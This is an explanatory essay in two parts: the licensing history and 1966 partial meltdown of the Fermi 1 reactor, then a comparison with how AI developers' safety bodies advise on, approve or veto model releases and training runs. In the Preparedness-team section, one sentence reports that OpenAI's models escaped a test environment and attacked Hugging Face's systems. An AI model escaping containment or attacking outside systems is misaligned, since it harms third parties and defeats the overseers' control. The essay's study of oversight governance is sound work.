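Edgerton found a second fault in the choice of site. About two million people lived within thirty miles, and he believed Congress had intended that no reactor should expose so many people to a possible disaster "without compelling reasons", which the AEC had not given. He left open whether compelling reasons could ever be enough, but *Atomic Energy Law*, a contemporary note in the Michigan Law Review, reported the ruling as saying that the 1954 Act did not authorise a reactor near a large population centre.

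Burger thought the court should not decide any of this yet. The AEC had only allowed PRDC to build a plant, and had expressly put off deciding whether it could operate safely. He wrote that the agency had to be free to "proceed step by step" because there was so much scientific uncertainty. He also accused his colleagues of taking over a judgement about the site that Congress had given to the AEC.

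The second objection is stronger than the first. The 1954 Act didn't mention compelling reasons, and it wasn't clear that the unions had ever raised the point with the AEC. But Burger's wish to wait depended on the AEC being as free to refuse a finished plant as a proposed one, which the unions doubted.

The ruling ordered PRDC to stop construction within fifteen days. It also threatened permits that the AEC had issued to other companies by the same procedure. PRDC obtained a stay that let it keep building, and on 14 November 1960 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case.

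### The Supreme Court reverses

On 12 June 1961 the U.S. Supreme Court restored the permit by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority.

Brennan began with the 1954 Act, which plainly provided for licensing in two steps. It required a definite safety finding before operation, but did not specify what the AEC had to find before construction. Both sides therefore turned to the AEC's own rule.

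Brennan thought the rule's wording showed that the finding before construction could be weaker. For a provisional permit, the AEC had to consider only the "general type" of reactor, but before operation it had to judge the "final design". The distinction also made practical sense to him because reactor designs changed quickly and engineers might solve a problem "in the very process of construction itself".

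Brennan gave weight to the AEC's reading because the agency had written the rule and had followed the same procedure for nine developmental power reactors. The Joint Committee knew about the procedure and had never suggested changing it. He admitted that it was often "shaky business" to read meaning into Congress's silence, but he treated this silence as approval.

Anderson had already objected to that argument when the government's lawyers used it. He wrote to Archibald Cox, who had presented the government's case, that the Joint Committee had muted its criticism only because the matter was before the courts. Cox replied that the committee seemed to accept licensing in two steps, whatever it thought of how the AEC had handled PRDC. He recalled the committee's staff director telling him that Congress would have to amend the law to allow two steps if the unions won. Anderson's protest therefore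 does more to weaken the claim that Congress approved of PRDC's permit than the claim that it approved of two-step licensing in general.

Brennan read the exchange between Humphrey and Hickenlooper differently from Edgerton. He thought the senators had been discussing hearings, notice and appeals, not how certain the AEC had to be about safety. The Joint Committee's 1954 report said the AEC must issue a licence if a company built its plant in accordance with the permit, but Brennan concluded that this sentence "must have been inadvertent". During the hearings on the bill, companies had complained that they might spend large sums on a reactor and then be refused permission to run it, and Congress had not changed the provision. One of those complaints came from a representative of the Detroit Edison group that later became PRDC.

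He dismissed Edgerton's requirement of compelling reasons for the site because neither the Act nor the AEC's rules contained it.

Justice William Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Hugo Black. He read the Act as requiring a safety finding "at the time the construction permit is issued or not at all". The AEC had admitted that nobody had positively established the reactor's safety, and he took this as proof that the agency had not made the finding. He called the majority's reading "a light-hearted approach" to "the most dangerous process that man has ever conceived". The second phrase overstated his evidence, which came from congressional hearings on nuclear war and on fallout from weapons tests. Those hearings contained little about the chance of an accident at a power plant.

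None of the courts decided whether Fermi 1 was safe. Edgerton held that the AEC's findings were legally insufficient and sent the case back to the agency. Brennan held that they were sufficient, and noted that the unions did not deny that substantial evidence supported them. Cox had told Anderson that Congress gave the courts no power to second-guess the AEC on safety, so the agency might make mistakes "which no one else can correct". Cox still thought the AEC was less likely than a court to misjudge a reactor's safety.

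### Money already spent

Douglas's most lasting argument was that building a plant creates pressure to approve it. "When millions have been invested," he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant." He attributed this partly to the wish to save the investment and partly to the agency's pride, since "no agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant'". Edgerton had likewise warned that the pressure to approve a finished reactor "may be irresistible".

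Both judges worried that officials would lower their standards. But even an honest official who applies the same test throughout can find a riskier reactor acceptable because money has been spent.

The following example is illustrative. Let *V* be the benefit of running a reactor, *C* the cost still to be paid before it can run, *L* the loss from a major accident, and *p* the probability of such an accident over the plant's life. Before construction, the project is worthwhile if the benefit exceeds the cost plus the expected loss:

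V > C + pL, so p must be below (V − C) / L

Once the builder has spent *C*, nobody can recover it by leaving the plant idle. Running the plant is then worthwhile if:

V > pL, so p must be below V / L

Suppose the benefit is $60 million. Take $43 million as the cost, which is close to PRDC's estimate, and $7 billion as the loss, the worst-case property damage in the AEC's 1957 accident study, WASH-740. The highest acceptable probability of an accident is:

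- before construction: ($60 million − $43 million) / $7 billion = about 0.24%
- after construction: $60 million / $7 billion = about 0.86%

The tolerable risk has risen to about three and a half times its earlier level without any bias. If research during construction put the probability at 0.5 per cent, the expected loss would be $35 million. Anyone who had known this at the start would not have built the reactor, because the project would have lost $18 million on average. Once the plant is finished, running it would gain $25 million on average, so the same person would approve it.

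In the Supreme Court, the AEC and PRDC conceded that the agency could not consider the company's investment when it ruled on an operating licence. That rule would not have prevented the limit from rising from 0.24 to 0.86 per cent, because the limit rises when the official ignores the money already spent. To keep it at 0.24 per cent, the official would have to treat the $43 million as if it could still be saved.

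A fixed limit on the probability of an accident would avoid the problem, because it would not change once the plant was built. The 1954 Act required "adequate protection" for the public, which could mean a fixed limit. The AEC's phrase "undue risk" left more room to weigh the danger against the value of the plant.

The example also supports the AEC's case for deciding in two steps. If the research showed a probability above 0.86 per cent, the AEC could refuse the licence, and the company would lose its money but nobody would be exposed to the danger. Building early can therefore be a reasonable gamble when good information is expected. The problem arises when the probability falls between the two limits, because the public then lives beside a reactor that nobody would have built had they known the risk.

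The calculation treats the whole country as one decision-maker, but PRDC's members and lenders were paying for most of the plant, while people living nearby would suffer most of the damage. The AEC stressed that the company was risking its own money, writing in May 1959 that PRDC was "assuming a substantial financial risk with its eyes wide open" and that the idea that this would put pressure on the agency was "quite absurd". Burger agreed that the large companies behind PRDC could afford to lose forty or fifty million dollars on what they knew was "a scientific gamble". Brennan wrote that the Court could not assume that the AEC would exceed its powers, and pointed to the remaining checks, including a public report from the Safeguards Committee, a hearing and a gradual increase in power.

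This is a good answer to any claim that PRDC deserved a licence because it had paid for a reactor. It does not change the arithmetic, since a finished plant is worth the same to the public whoever would bear the loss if it stood idle. It also does not address Douglas's point about the agency's pride. The AEC had selected the project, promised it research and defended it in three rounds of litigation, so a reactor that never ran would have embarrassed the agency too.

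Strauss's letter to Cole gives some support to the unions' fear. In 1957, early in construction, the AEC's chairman was already arguing that the company's spending entitled it to the agency's help. But he was asking for research money, and he insisted that the contract left the safety question open. Burger conceded that a large investment might have "a subtle influence" on licensing in a mature industry such as broadcasting, but he could not believe that commissioners under oath would approve a dangerous reactor to rescue its investors. When the Supreme Court ruled in June 1961, the AEC had not yet had to decide whether PRDC could run the plant.

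## The finished reactor and its accident, 1961 to 1972

In July 1961, a month after the Supreme Court restored the construction permit, PRDC filed a revised application for a licence to run the reactor. The plant was to produce up to 200 megawatts of heat, enough for about 66 megawatts of electricity. By the autumn of 1962 the company was asking to start at no more than 1 megawatt of heat.

### The committee withdraws its reservations

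The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards examined the design in June 1962 and the application in October. Its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) concluded that PRDC could operate the reactor at up to 1 megawatt "without undue hazard to the health and safety of the public". The report added that a "considerable body of data" had removed the reservations in the committee's letters of 1955 and 1956.

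Much of the data came from other fast reactors. Britain had started one at Dounreay in Scotland, the Soviet Union had BR-5, and Argonne had run two more cores in EBR-I, the Idaho reactor that partly melted in 1955. The committee said it could now evaluate the temperature and power coefficients, distortion of the core, the Doppler effect and the containment system more accurately, and it found the results reassuring. These topics covered most of what it had asked about in 1956. The committee said that all its reservations were gone, but it gave no figures and did not separately mention its earlier fear that molten fuel might gather into a critical mass.

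The committee reached this view before the start-up of EBR-II, the larger Argonne reactor whose results Harvey Brooks had wanted to see first. But the risk was much smaller at 1 megawatt, and the committee did not consider full power until November 1964, when EBR-II had been running for a year. It then approved operation at up to 200 megawatts.

The AEC gave PRDC a provisional operating licence, and the reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 23 August 1963. The staff spent more than two years on tests below 1 megawatt. The AEC issued the high-power licence on 17 December 1965 (Costello, 1968, *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*). The operators then raised the power in steps, to 20 megawatts in January 1966, 67 on 1 April and 100 on 8 July. In 1956, the committee had recommended a gradual increase like this.

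### The afternoon of 5 October 1966

The core consisted of 105 square bundles of fuel, called subassemblies, each containing 140 thin pins. Liquid sodium entered a chamber underneath, flowed up through a nozzle at the foot of each bundle and carried away the heat. If something covered a nozzle, the fuel above it would overheat while the rest of the core stayed cool.

The first signs of trouble came in June 1966, when instruments showed sodium leaving one fuel bundle 20 to 25 per cent hotter than sodium leaving the others. During a sixty-hour run at half power in August, some readings were 40 to 47 per cent too high. The staff did not know whether the fuel or the thermometers were at fault, so they shut the reactor down and moved four of the suspect bundles to new positions. If the high readings moved with the bundles, the fuel was probably the cause.

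*Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) accuses the staff of dismissing the warnings. It was written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the nuclear industry. The accusation is a little harsh, since moving the bundles was a sensible way to check the instruments. But the staff could only complete the check by heating the suspect fuel again.

The operators restarted the reactor on 4 October. By the middle of the next afternoon it was producing about 15 per cent of full power, and some outlet temperatures were again too high. The operators noticed that they had withdrawn the control rods further than they should have needed to. Lochbaum explains that some of the fuel had already melted and moved out of place, so it was contributing less to the chain reaction, and the operators had unknowingly compensated by pulling out the rods.

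At 3:09 p.m., radiation alarms sounded in the reactor building's ventilation ducts, and dampers automatically sealed the ducts. Monitors in four other parts of the plant also gave high readings. The operators shut the reactor down.

Bucknor, Brunett and Grabaskas reviewed the technical evidence for Argonne in *Toward a Mechanistic Source Term in Advanced Reactors* (2016). The event took about an hour, while the power was rising to 31 megawatts. Four bundles were damaged, and much of the fuel in two of them melted. Sodium was probably flowing through those two at about 3 per cent of the normal rate, and through the other two at 10 and 30 per cent. Analysts estimated that the pins failed soon after passing 1,100 degrees Celsius and that the fuel reached about 1,400. When the molten fuel broke through the walls of its bundles, sodium in the gaps between them cooled it, and the melting did not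 spread to the neighbouring bundles.

### Counting melted pins from outside

Nobody could look into the core straight away, so the plant's staff estimated the damage from the radioactive material that had escaped into the sodium and into the gas above it:

melted pins = radioactivity found ÷ (radioactivity in one pin × fraction that escapes when a pin melts)

The staff measured 5.04 curies of iodine 131 in the sodium, and an average pin contained 0.33 curies. That implied about 15 melted pins if each released all its iodine, or about 153 if each released a tenth. Caesium gave a similar range, from 16 to 162. Strontium 89 implied more than 3,000 melted pins if each released a tenth of its strontium, a result the staff never explained.

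After workers removed the damaged bundles, an early examination suggested that slightly more than one bundle's worth of fuel, or about 140 pins, had melted. Later reports put the amount at two bundles' worth, or 280 pins, about 2 per cent of the 14,700 in the core.

Small amounts of radioactive xenon and krypton gas leaked into the containment building. According to Bucknor and colleagues, radiation there did not reach dangerous levels, no worker received a significant dose, and the building sealed automatically, which prevented any significant release through the plant's stack.

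### A loose plate

The engineers took until January 1968 to identify the object they had found under the core as a triangular sheet of zirconium, a metal with a high melting point. The sheet was about a millimetre thick and was one of six that PRDC had fixed, each with three screws, to a cone at the bottom of the reactor vessel. Newspapers reported instead that a beer can left by construction workers had blocked the sodium.

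The cone and its zirconium lining were a safety feature. If the core melted, the cone was supposed to spread the falling fuel so that it could not collect into a critical mass, and the lining was supposed to protect the cone from the heat. The part that blocked the coolant was therefore meant to guard against one of the accidents the Safeguards Committee feared most. The committee had asked in 1956 for research on a structure that would spread melted fuel in this way, but there is no evidence that its request led to this lining.

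Engineers pulled the crumpled sheet out through a sodium pipe in March 1968. They put a similar object into a test rig, and Costello, an engineer on the project, reported that it could have blocked the flow enough to melt the two bundles. That seemed to explain the melting, but the engineers still wanted to remove the other five sheets, and in November they drained the sodium from the vessel to reach them. They found that a second sheet had come out of place and stuck to the underside of the plate that supported the core. It dropped to the floor when a viewing instrument touched it.

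Costello (1969), in a later issue of the *Compilation*, judged this second sheet the more likely cause because it was flatter and could have covered several nozzles at once. Nobody knew when it had come loose. A loose sheet would also explain that summer's puzzling temperatures. According to the NRC's *Selected SFR Operating Experience*, a set of training slides on sodium-cooled fast reactors, the flowing sodium had apparently moved the metal so that it covered different nozzles on different start-ups.

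It is less clear who reviewed the lining. Bucknor and colleagues call it a late addition to the design, and Touran dates its installation to 1959. Lochbaum argues that anyone reviewing the change should have asked what would happen if the lining broke loose, but he does not establish whether the AEC or the Safeguards Committee ever examined it. The lining had been in the vessel for about three years when the committee reviewed the plant in 1962, but the committee did not mention it in its letter that October.

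### "We Almost Lost Detroit"

The accident became famous through John G. Fuller's book *We Almost Lost Detroit* (1975). Vivian (1979) wrote from the University of Michigan to a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the book and leaflets by local anti-nuclear groups claimed the reactor had been extremely hazardous for many months after the accident and might have melted down. He asked whether an honest insiders' report existed. Felton (1979) replied for the agency with four old AEC records, the earliest dated six weeks after the accident. The campaign group Beyond Nuclear still called the accident a "near-catastrophe" in *50 years since the "We Almost Lost Detroit" partial core meltdown* (2016).

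The engineers' evidence suggests that the accident did not come close to endangering Detroit. To do so, it would have had to melt far more fuel, bring that fuel together in a way that restarted the chain reaction, and release enough energy to break open the containment building. Bucknor and colleagues describe melting that stopped at two fuel bundles and a building that sealed itself as intended. Their account of what happened is much more convincing than the title of Fuller's book.

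The critics' case is stronger on what the operators knew. For some time after the accident nobody knew how much fuel had melted or where it had gone, and it took more than two years to find both pieces of metal. The October 1966 accident was a long way from destroying a city, but it does not prove that every blockage would have ended mildly. The reactor was running at less than a sixth of full power, so the fuel was producing much less heat than it would have at full power when the sodium stopped flowing.

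### Restart and closure

PRDC removed the remaining zirconium sheets and did not replace them. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*, engineers had concluded that the total loss of coolant flow the sheets were meant to guard against was impossible. The company also fitted guards at the inlets of the bundles in the high-pressure part of the core, to stop a loose object from cutting off the sodium. It installed a monitor to detect neutrons released into the coolant by damaged fuel, and an analyser to warn operators of a fault.

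In December 1969 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed these changes in its *Report on Enrico Fermi 1*. It agreed that the guards made the plant safer and concluded that the reactor could again run at up to 200 megawatts "without undue risk". But its approval covered only a programme of tests and a demonstration at full power, which PRDC expected to take about six months. If the company wanted to run the plant for much longer to test fuel, or to switch to another fuel such as uranium oxide, the committee thought that a broader review might be necessary.

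The reactor restarted in 1970 and reached full power that October, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. It was then more than ten years behind PRDC's original schedule. PRDC's *Retirement of the Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant* (1975) explains that the company's executive committee decided in November 1972 to close the reactor because PRDC could not raise all the money for a six-year programme with an oxide core. The accident had delayed the project by more than three years, which probably hurt its finances, but PRDC did not give safety as the reason for closing.

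Dismantling cost about $6.9 million. PRDC paid the government nearly $1.6 million to take away the uranium blanket, which contained about six and a half kilograms of plutonium. Detroit Edison kept the plant's turbine in service with steam from an oil-fired boiler.

### Whether the accident proved the committee right

The committee had three specific fears in 1956, and the accident realised none of them.

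The committee had worried most about a positive temperature coefficient. In October 1966 the operators had to pull the control rods out further than expected to raise the power, the opposite of a runaway. The fuel melted because it had lost its coolant. The committee had also feared that molten fuel would collect into a critical mass. This did not happen either, but only about 2 per cent of the pins melted, so the accident was not a severe test of that fear. The containment building kept in almost all the radioactive gas, but no explosion tested its strength.

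Brooks's warning about surprises from trivial details proved much more accurate, since the fault came from a thin sheet of metal with three screws in it. But the prototype he proposed might not have revealed the fault. PRDC added the lining late, so an earlier reactor would have revealed it only if its builders had added the same part. Brooks had also admitted that his warning applied to every new industrial reactor, so one surprise at Fermi 1 is weak evidence on whether the AEC should have treated PRDC differently from other applicants.

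Blocked coolant was a known danger before the 1966 accident at Fermi 1, though the source of that blockage was a surprise. In July 1959 an oily fluid leaked into the sodium coolant of the Sodium Reactor Experiment in California and formed particles that restricted the flow, damaging 13 of the reactor's 43 fuel elements. The operators kept running the reactor for days despite odd temperatures. The Safeguards Committee listed a report on that damage among the documents for its 1962 review of Fermi 1.

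The committee approved full power in November 1964, which makes it harder to treat the accident as proof that the committee was right in 1956. It had never predicted an accident. It had said that it lacked information, and by 1962 it thought it had enough. This partly supports the three commissioners who voted for the permit, because they had counted on research to answer the committee's questions before the reactor ran, and in the committee's judgement it did. The committee's doubt about timing was also reasonable, since PRDC had planned to run the reactor by 1959 or 1960 and the committee did not withdraw its reservations until October 1962.

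The absence of a disaster is weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose that in 1963 someone thought it equally likely that Fermi 1 had a 1 in 100 chance each year of a disastrous release and that it had a 1 in 100,000 chance. Counting both periods of operation, the reactor ran for about five years without one:

- chance of five safe years if the risk is 1 in 100: 0.99⁵ = about 0.951
- chance of five safe years if the risk is 1 in 100,000: 0.99999⁵ = about 1.000
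- updated probability that the risk was 1 in 100: 0.951 ÷ (0.951 + 1.000) = about 49%

Five safe years should lower that person's belief in the higher risk only from 50 to 49 per cent, even though the higher risk is a thousand times the lower one. A disaster would have been far stronger evidence of high risk, but a reasonable decision can still lead to disaster, and a reckless one can turn out well.

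Whether the AEC decided well in August 1956 depends on what the commissioners knew then and what they could have found out. They apparently did not consult the committee about PRDC's containment report before voting, and that failure would be just as open to criticism if the zirconium had not come loose.

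## Who can stop a release at an AI developer

When the AEC approved Fermi 1 in 1956, its safety committee had no legal right to be heard. AI developers mostly write their own rules on whether management must hear from safety reviewers before releasing a model and whether it must follow their advice.

The Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and its main investor at the time, Microsoft, carried out some of the earliest formal reviews. Microsoft said in October 2023 that the two companies had set up the process in 2021. They agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review, and the board examined models that reached those levels before their first release. It reviewed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and Microsoft built into its Bing search engine. The board included people from outside OpenAI, but Microsoft also wanted to sell products based on the model.

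### The first written frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in February 2025, though xAI's was a draft. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes accountability among these elements, meaning that developers intend to set up internal and external oversight of how they carry out their policies. The details differ a great deal between developers.

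OpenAI's 2023 framework created the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company. Aleksander Madry, who led the new Preparedness team, told Bloomberg that his team would send the group a monthly report. The group would then make recommendations to Sam Altman, the chief executive, and to the board. Altman and his leadership team would decide whether to release a model, but the board could reverse their decision, according to the Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore.

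A month earlier, OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman, but he had returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. The new framework therefore gave the power to overrule the chief executive to a board that had just failed to remove him.

In May 2024, OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee to oversee major releases. That September, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee with the authority to delay a launch over safety concerns (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*).

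### How OpenAI decides on a release

The current rules come from the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but it was still applying this version in September.

The first step is to decide whether a model needs a review. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, major new agents that only its own staff will use, and updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, which is useful because management could otherwise avoid a review by calling a new model an update.

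OpenAI's testers then run automated tests in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability to speed up AI research. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. OpenAI sets a score for each test in advance, and a model that reaches it may have reached a capability threshold. The testers put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.

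If the model has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It describes how the model could cause severe harm in the planned release, how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and where the evidence is weak. The Safety Advisory Group then has three options:

- It can say that it is confident the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and recommend release.
- It can ask for more evidence that the safeguards work.
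- It can find the safeguards insufficient, and recommend better ones or a more limited release.

The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release only if it is confident, so those who want to release the model bear the burden of proof. The Safeguards Committee put the same burden on PRDC in its letter of June 1956. A request by the group for more evidence would be a close modern equivalent of that letter.

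The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The framework also lets leadership decide without the group's participation, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This is presumably meant to stop reviewers from blocking a release by never finishing. But it makes a bypass hard to identify, because although OpenAI requires a Capabilities Report for every covered model, its leadership can apparently act before the group has advised.

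Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms, which it can renew, and picks the chair. If the members disagree, the chair decides. The Safeguards Committee had more protection after 1957, when its members served four-year terms and chose their own chairman.

OpenAI asks its advisory group to keep recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still mitigating risks". Harvey Brooks had wanted the Safeguards Committee to leave concerns about disruption to the commissioners. If OpenAI's advisers soften their advice to limit disruption, the chief executive may weigh the drawbacks of delay again, after the advisers have already allowed for them.

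### What the board knows

OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports from management. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, in which Korbak, Wang and Balesni protested against their dismissal from OpenAI in October 2026, addresses both this committee and the Safety Advisory Group as bodies that oversee safety.

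But the board has to learn of a disagreement in time to act on it. In 2023, OpenAI planned for the Safety Advisory Group to send its recommendations to both the chief executive and the board. Under the 2025 framework, the recommendations go to leadership, and the committee gets "visibility into processes". The committee can ask for the recommendations, but the framework does not require management to send them before a release or to tell the directors when it has rejected a recommendation. A director who learned of the disagreement a week after the launch could still have the model withdrawn, unless OpenAI had published its weights.

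OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Its threshold for severe harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, much lower than the Preparedness Framework's threshold of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The newer framework says OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. To explain who makes that decision, it refers readers to the same appendix that gives the chief executive the final word. The European rules also give a role to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks for the EU.

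### Records and publication

OpenAI promises to document the reports its Safety Advisory Group receives and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, though OpenAI may withhold very sensitive information. This is better access than Michigan's governor had in 1956, but only employees have it.

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish an account of its tests and its reasons for releasing the model, but not the group's recommendation. If the chief executive released a model after the group had asked for more evidence, OpenAI could keep its promise without disclosing that request.

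Two announcements about Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing in the summer of 2026, illustrate the difference. On 7 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. The AEC, by contrast, kept the EBR-I meltdown from the public for months. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained why the company now believed that the safeguards were good enough for release. It gave test results in some detail but did not mention the Safety Advisory Group, so readers cannot tell whether every member of the group shared this belief or the chief executive disagreed with them.

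The chief executive also makes the final decision on changes to the Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the usual process. In April 2025, Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that the framework covers. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that other policies would deal with it. The 2026 legal document lists harmful manipulation as a risk, but OpenAI calls its approach there "exploratory" and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

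### When a rival releases a risky model

The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy contained a similar provision in 2025.

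A reasonable argument for relaxing the safeguards is that if anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm but have the same drawbacks. The requirement to announce the change is also stricter than any rule in the framework about rejected advice.

The weakness is that small increases can add up. In an invented example, a reckless release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 to 2 per cent. Another developer then calculates that weaker safeguards on its own model would add 0.1 percentage points, and its managers decide that this is not a meaningful increase. If ten developers reason in the same way, they add:

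10 × 0.1 = 1 percentage point

Together they have increased the risk as much as the reckless release did, though each met the condition. Requiring a company to be safer than its rival helps only a little, since it can be safer than a reckless competitor and still be careless.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company divided the team's work among existing teams and described the change as streamlining ahead of selling shares to the public. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

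On 18 August OpenAI disputed the report, saying it had not disbanded the team. Its president, Greg Brockman, defended the reorganisation, saying it would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", CTech reported.

These accounts conflict on whether the team still existed, but both sides agree that OpenAI had reorganised its safety work. Even if the team still existed, it is unclear how much independence its testers had left, because a company can keep a team's name while moving much of its work elsewhere. Several senior people had also left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, among the departures from OpenAI's safety and alignment teams.

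The reorganisation did not obviously break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's 2023 framework made the Preparedness team responsible for research, evaluations and regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 version requires the reports but does not name a team to write them.

Brockman's argument resembles the one the AEC made against a separate regulator, which was that safety reviewers need to work beside researchers. It has some force in AI, where models change every few months and testers need early access to them. But a tester who reports to the manager responsible for a launch has more to lose by delaying it. The effect of integration on the quality of the tests depends largely on who sets the testers' deadlines and pay, which neither the report nor the denial addressed.

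### Vetoes over training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally the document would be a *safety case*, an organised argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of the run. OpenAI called this a long-term aim and admitted that such arguments would be harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

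Under OpenAI's guidelines, the safety case covers how the company trains the model to behave, isolates it from other systems, and monitors it during the run. A colleague then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The team that wants to train the model has to reply. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run, according to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The Safety and Security Committee can also read the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check it. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected to change them.

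OpenAI proposed to give its head of safety a power over training runs that its Safety Advisory Group does not have over releases. The dissent report also improves on the release rules, because it makes someone responsible for arguing the other side. Members of the Safeguards Committee had no such way to express their disagreements in the committee's compromise letter of 1956.

Everyone with a veto is an OpenAI executive. One of them runs research, and the guidelines hold the leaders of a run accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. That gives these leaders a reason to take safety seriously, but they still have an interest in finishing the run. The head of safety's veto is most effective if they can use it without fear of losing their job.

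### Sign-off at other developers

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees how the company carries out the policy, jointly decided whether a release could go ahead. They judged whether the model had reached a capability threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision, the staff's report and any comments on it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to be independent of Anthropic's investors, with the power to elect a majority of the board.

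Because the two had to decide together, the Responsible Scaling Officer seems to have had something close to a veto. But Jared Kaplan, who took over the role in October 2024, was not an outsider, since he was also a co-founder of the company and its chief science officer. The stronger protection was that the directors received the comments before the company acted. Anthropic's board also had to approve changes to the policy, whereas at OpenAI the chief executive decides on such changes.

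Google DeepMind relied on internal councils. Under the February 2025 version of its framework, a company governance body had to find the safety case adequate before the general release of any model that had reached a critical capability level. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a third version that September, and the company updated it in April 2026.

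The frameworks that Meta and Microsoft published in February 2025 left release decisions to senior managers. At Meta, a leadership team could approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, decided after receiving a written recommendation. In its draft framework, xAI proposed naming an owner for each major risk. These documents had much less detail on disagreements than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so the table compares only OpenAI and Anthropic with the AEC.

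| Decision | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse it | Is dissent recorded? | Is the advice published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEC, construction permit, 1956 | Safeguards Committee | Majority of commissioners | Courts | Commissioners' votes, but not the split in the committee | Only in October, after the vote |
| AEC, under the 1957 Act | Safeguards Committee | Majority of commissioners, after a hearing | Courts | Members could add their own remarks | Yes, except classified parts |
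| OpenAI, release | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board | The group's reasoning, with no separate rule for a minority view | No promise to publish; staff can request a summary |
| OpenAI, frontier training (guidelines of September 2026) | Author of the dissent report | Senior leaders, each with a veto | Any of them can block a run | Yes, in the dissent report | Open to the board's safety committee and auditors |
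| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Staff and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board | Comments go to the board and the Trust | Summaries of the reports |

### Advice or a veto

The best argument for giving safety reviewers only an advisory role is that it leaves the chief executive clearly responsible. If a release goes badly, the chief executive cannot say that a committee approved it. Reviewers can also report every doubt, because a doubt does not automatically stop a product. Reviewers with the power to end a project may hesitate to use it, and colleagues will press them to approve.

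But the chief executive must answer to somebody who knows what the advice was. At OpenAI that is mainly the board, which may not see the advice before a release. Customers and people who could be harmed see it only if the company chooses to publish it. The argument worked better for the AEC after 1957, when anyone could compare the committee's report with the Commission's decision.

*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2023 version, argued for a binding veto. Under its proposal, four groups would all have to approve a risky release or the continuation of training past a checkpoint, and any one of them could halt work immediately in an emergency. It gave the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in January 1986. Engineers had warned about the cold but could only advise against launching.

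Morton Thiokol, which employed the engineers and made the shuttle's booster rockets, had something like a veto, because a NASA official had said he would not launch against the company's recommendation. Its managers first recommended against launching, but after NASA challenged them, they overruled their engineers and signed a recommendation to launch. A veto might have saved the crew if the engineers themselves had held it, but NASA would then have pressured them instead.

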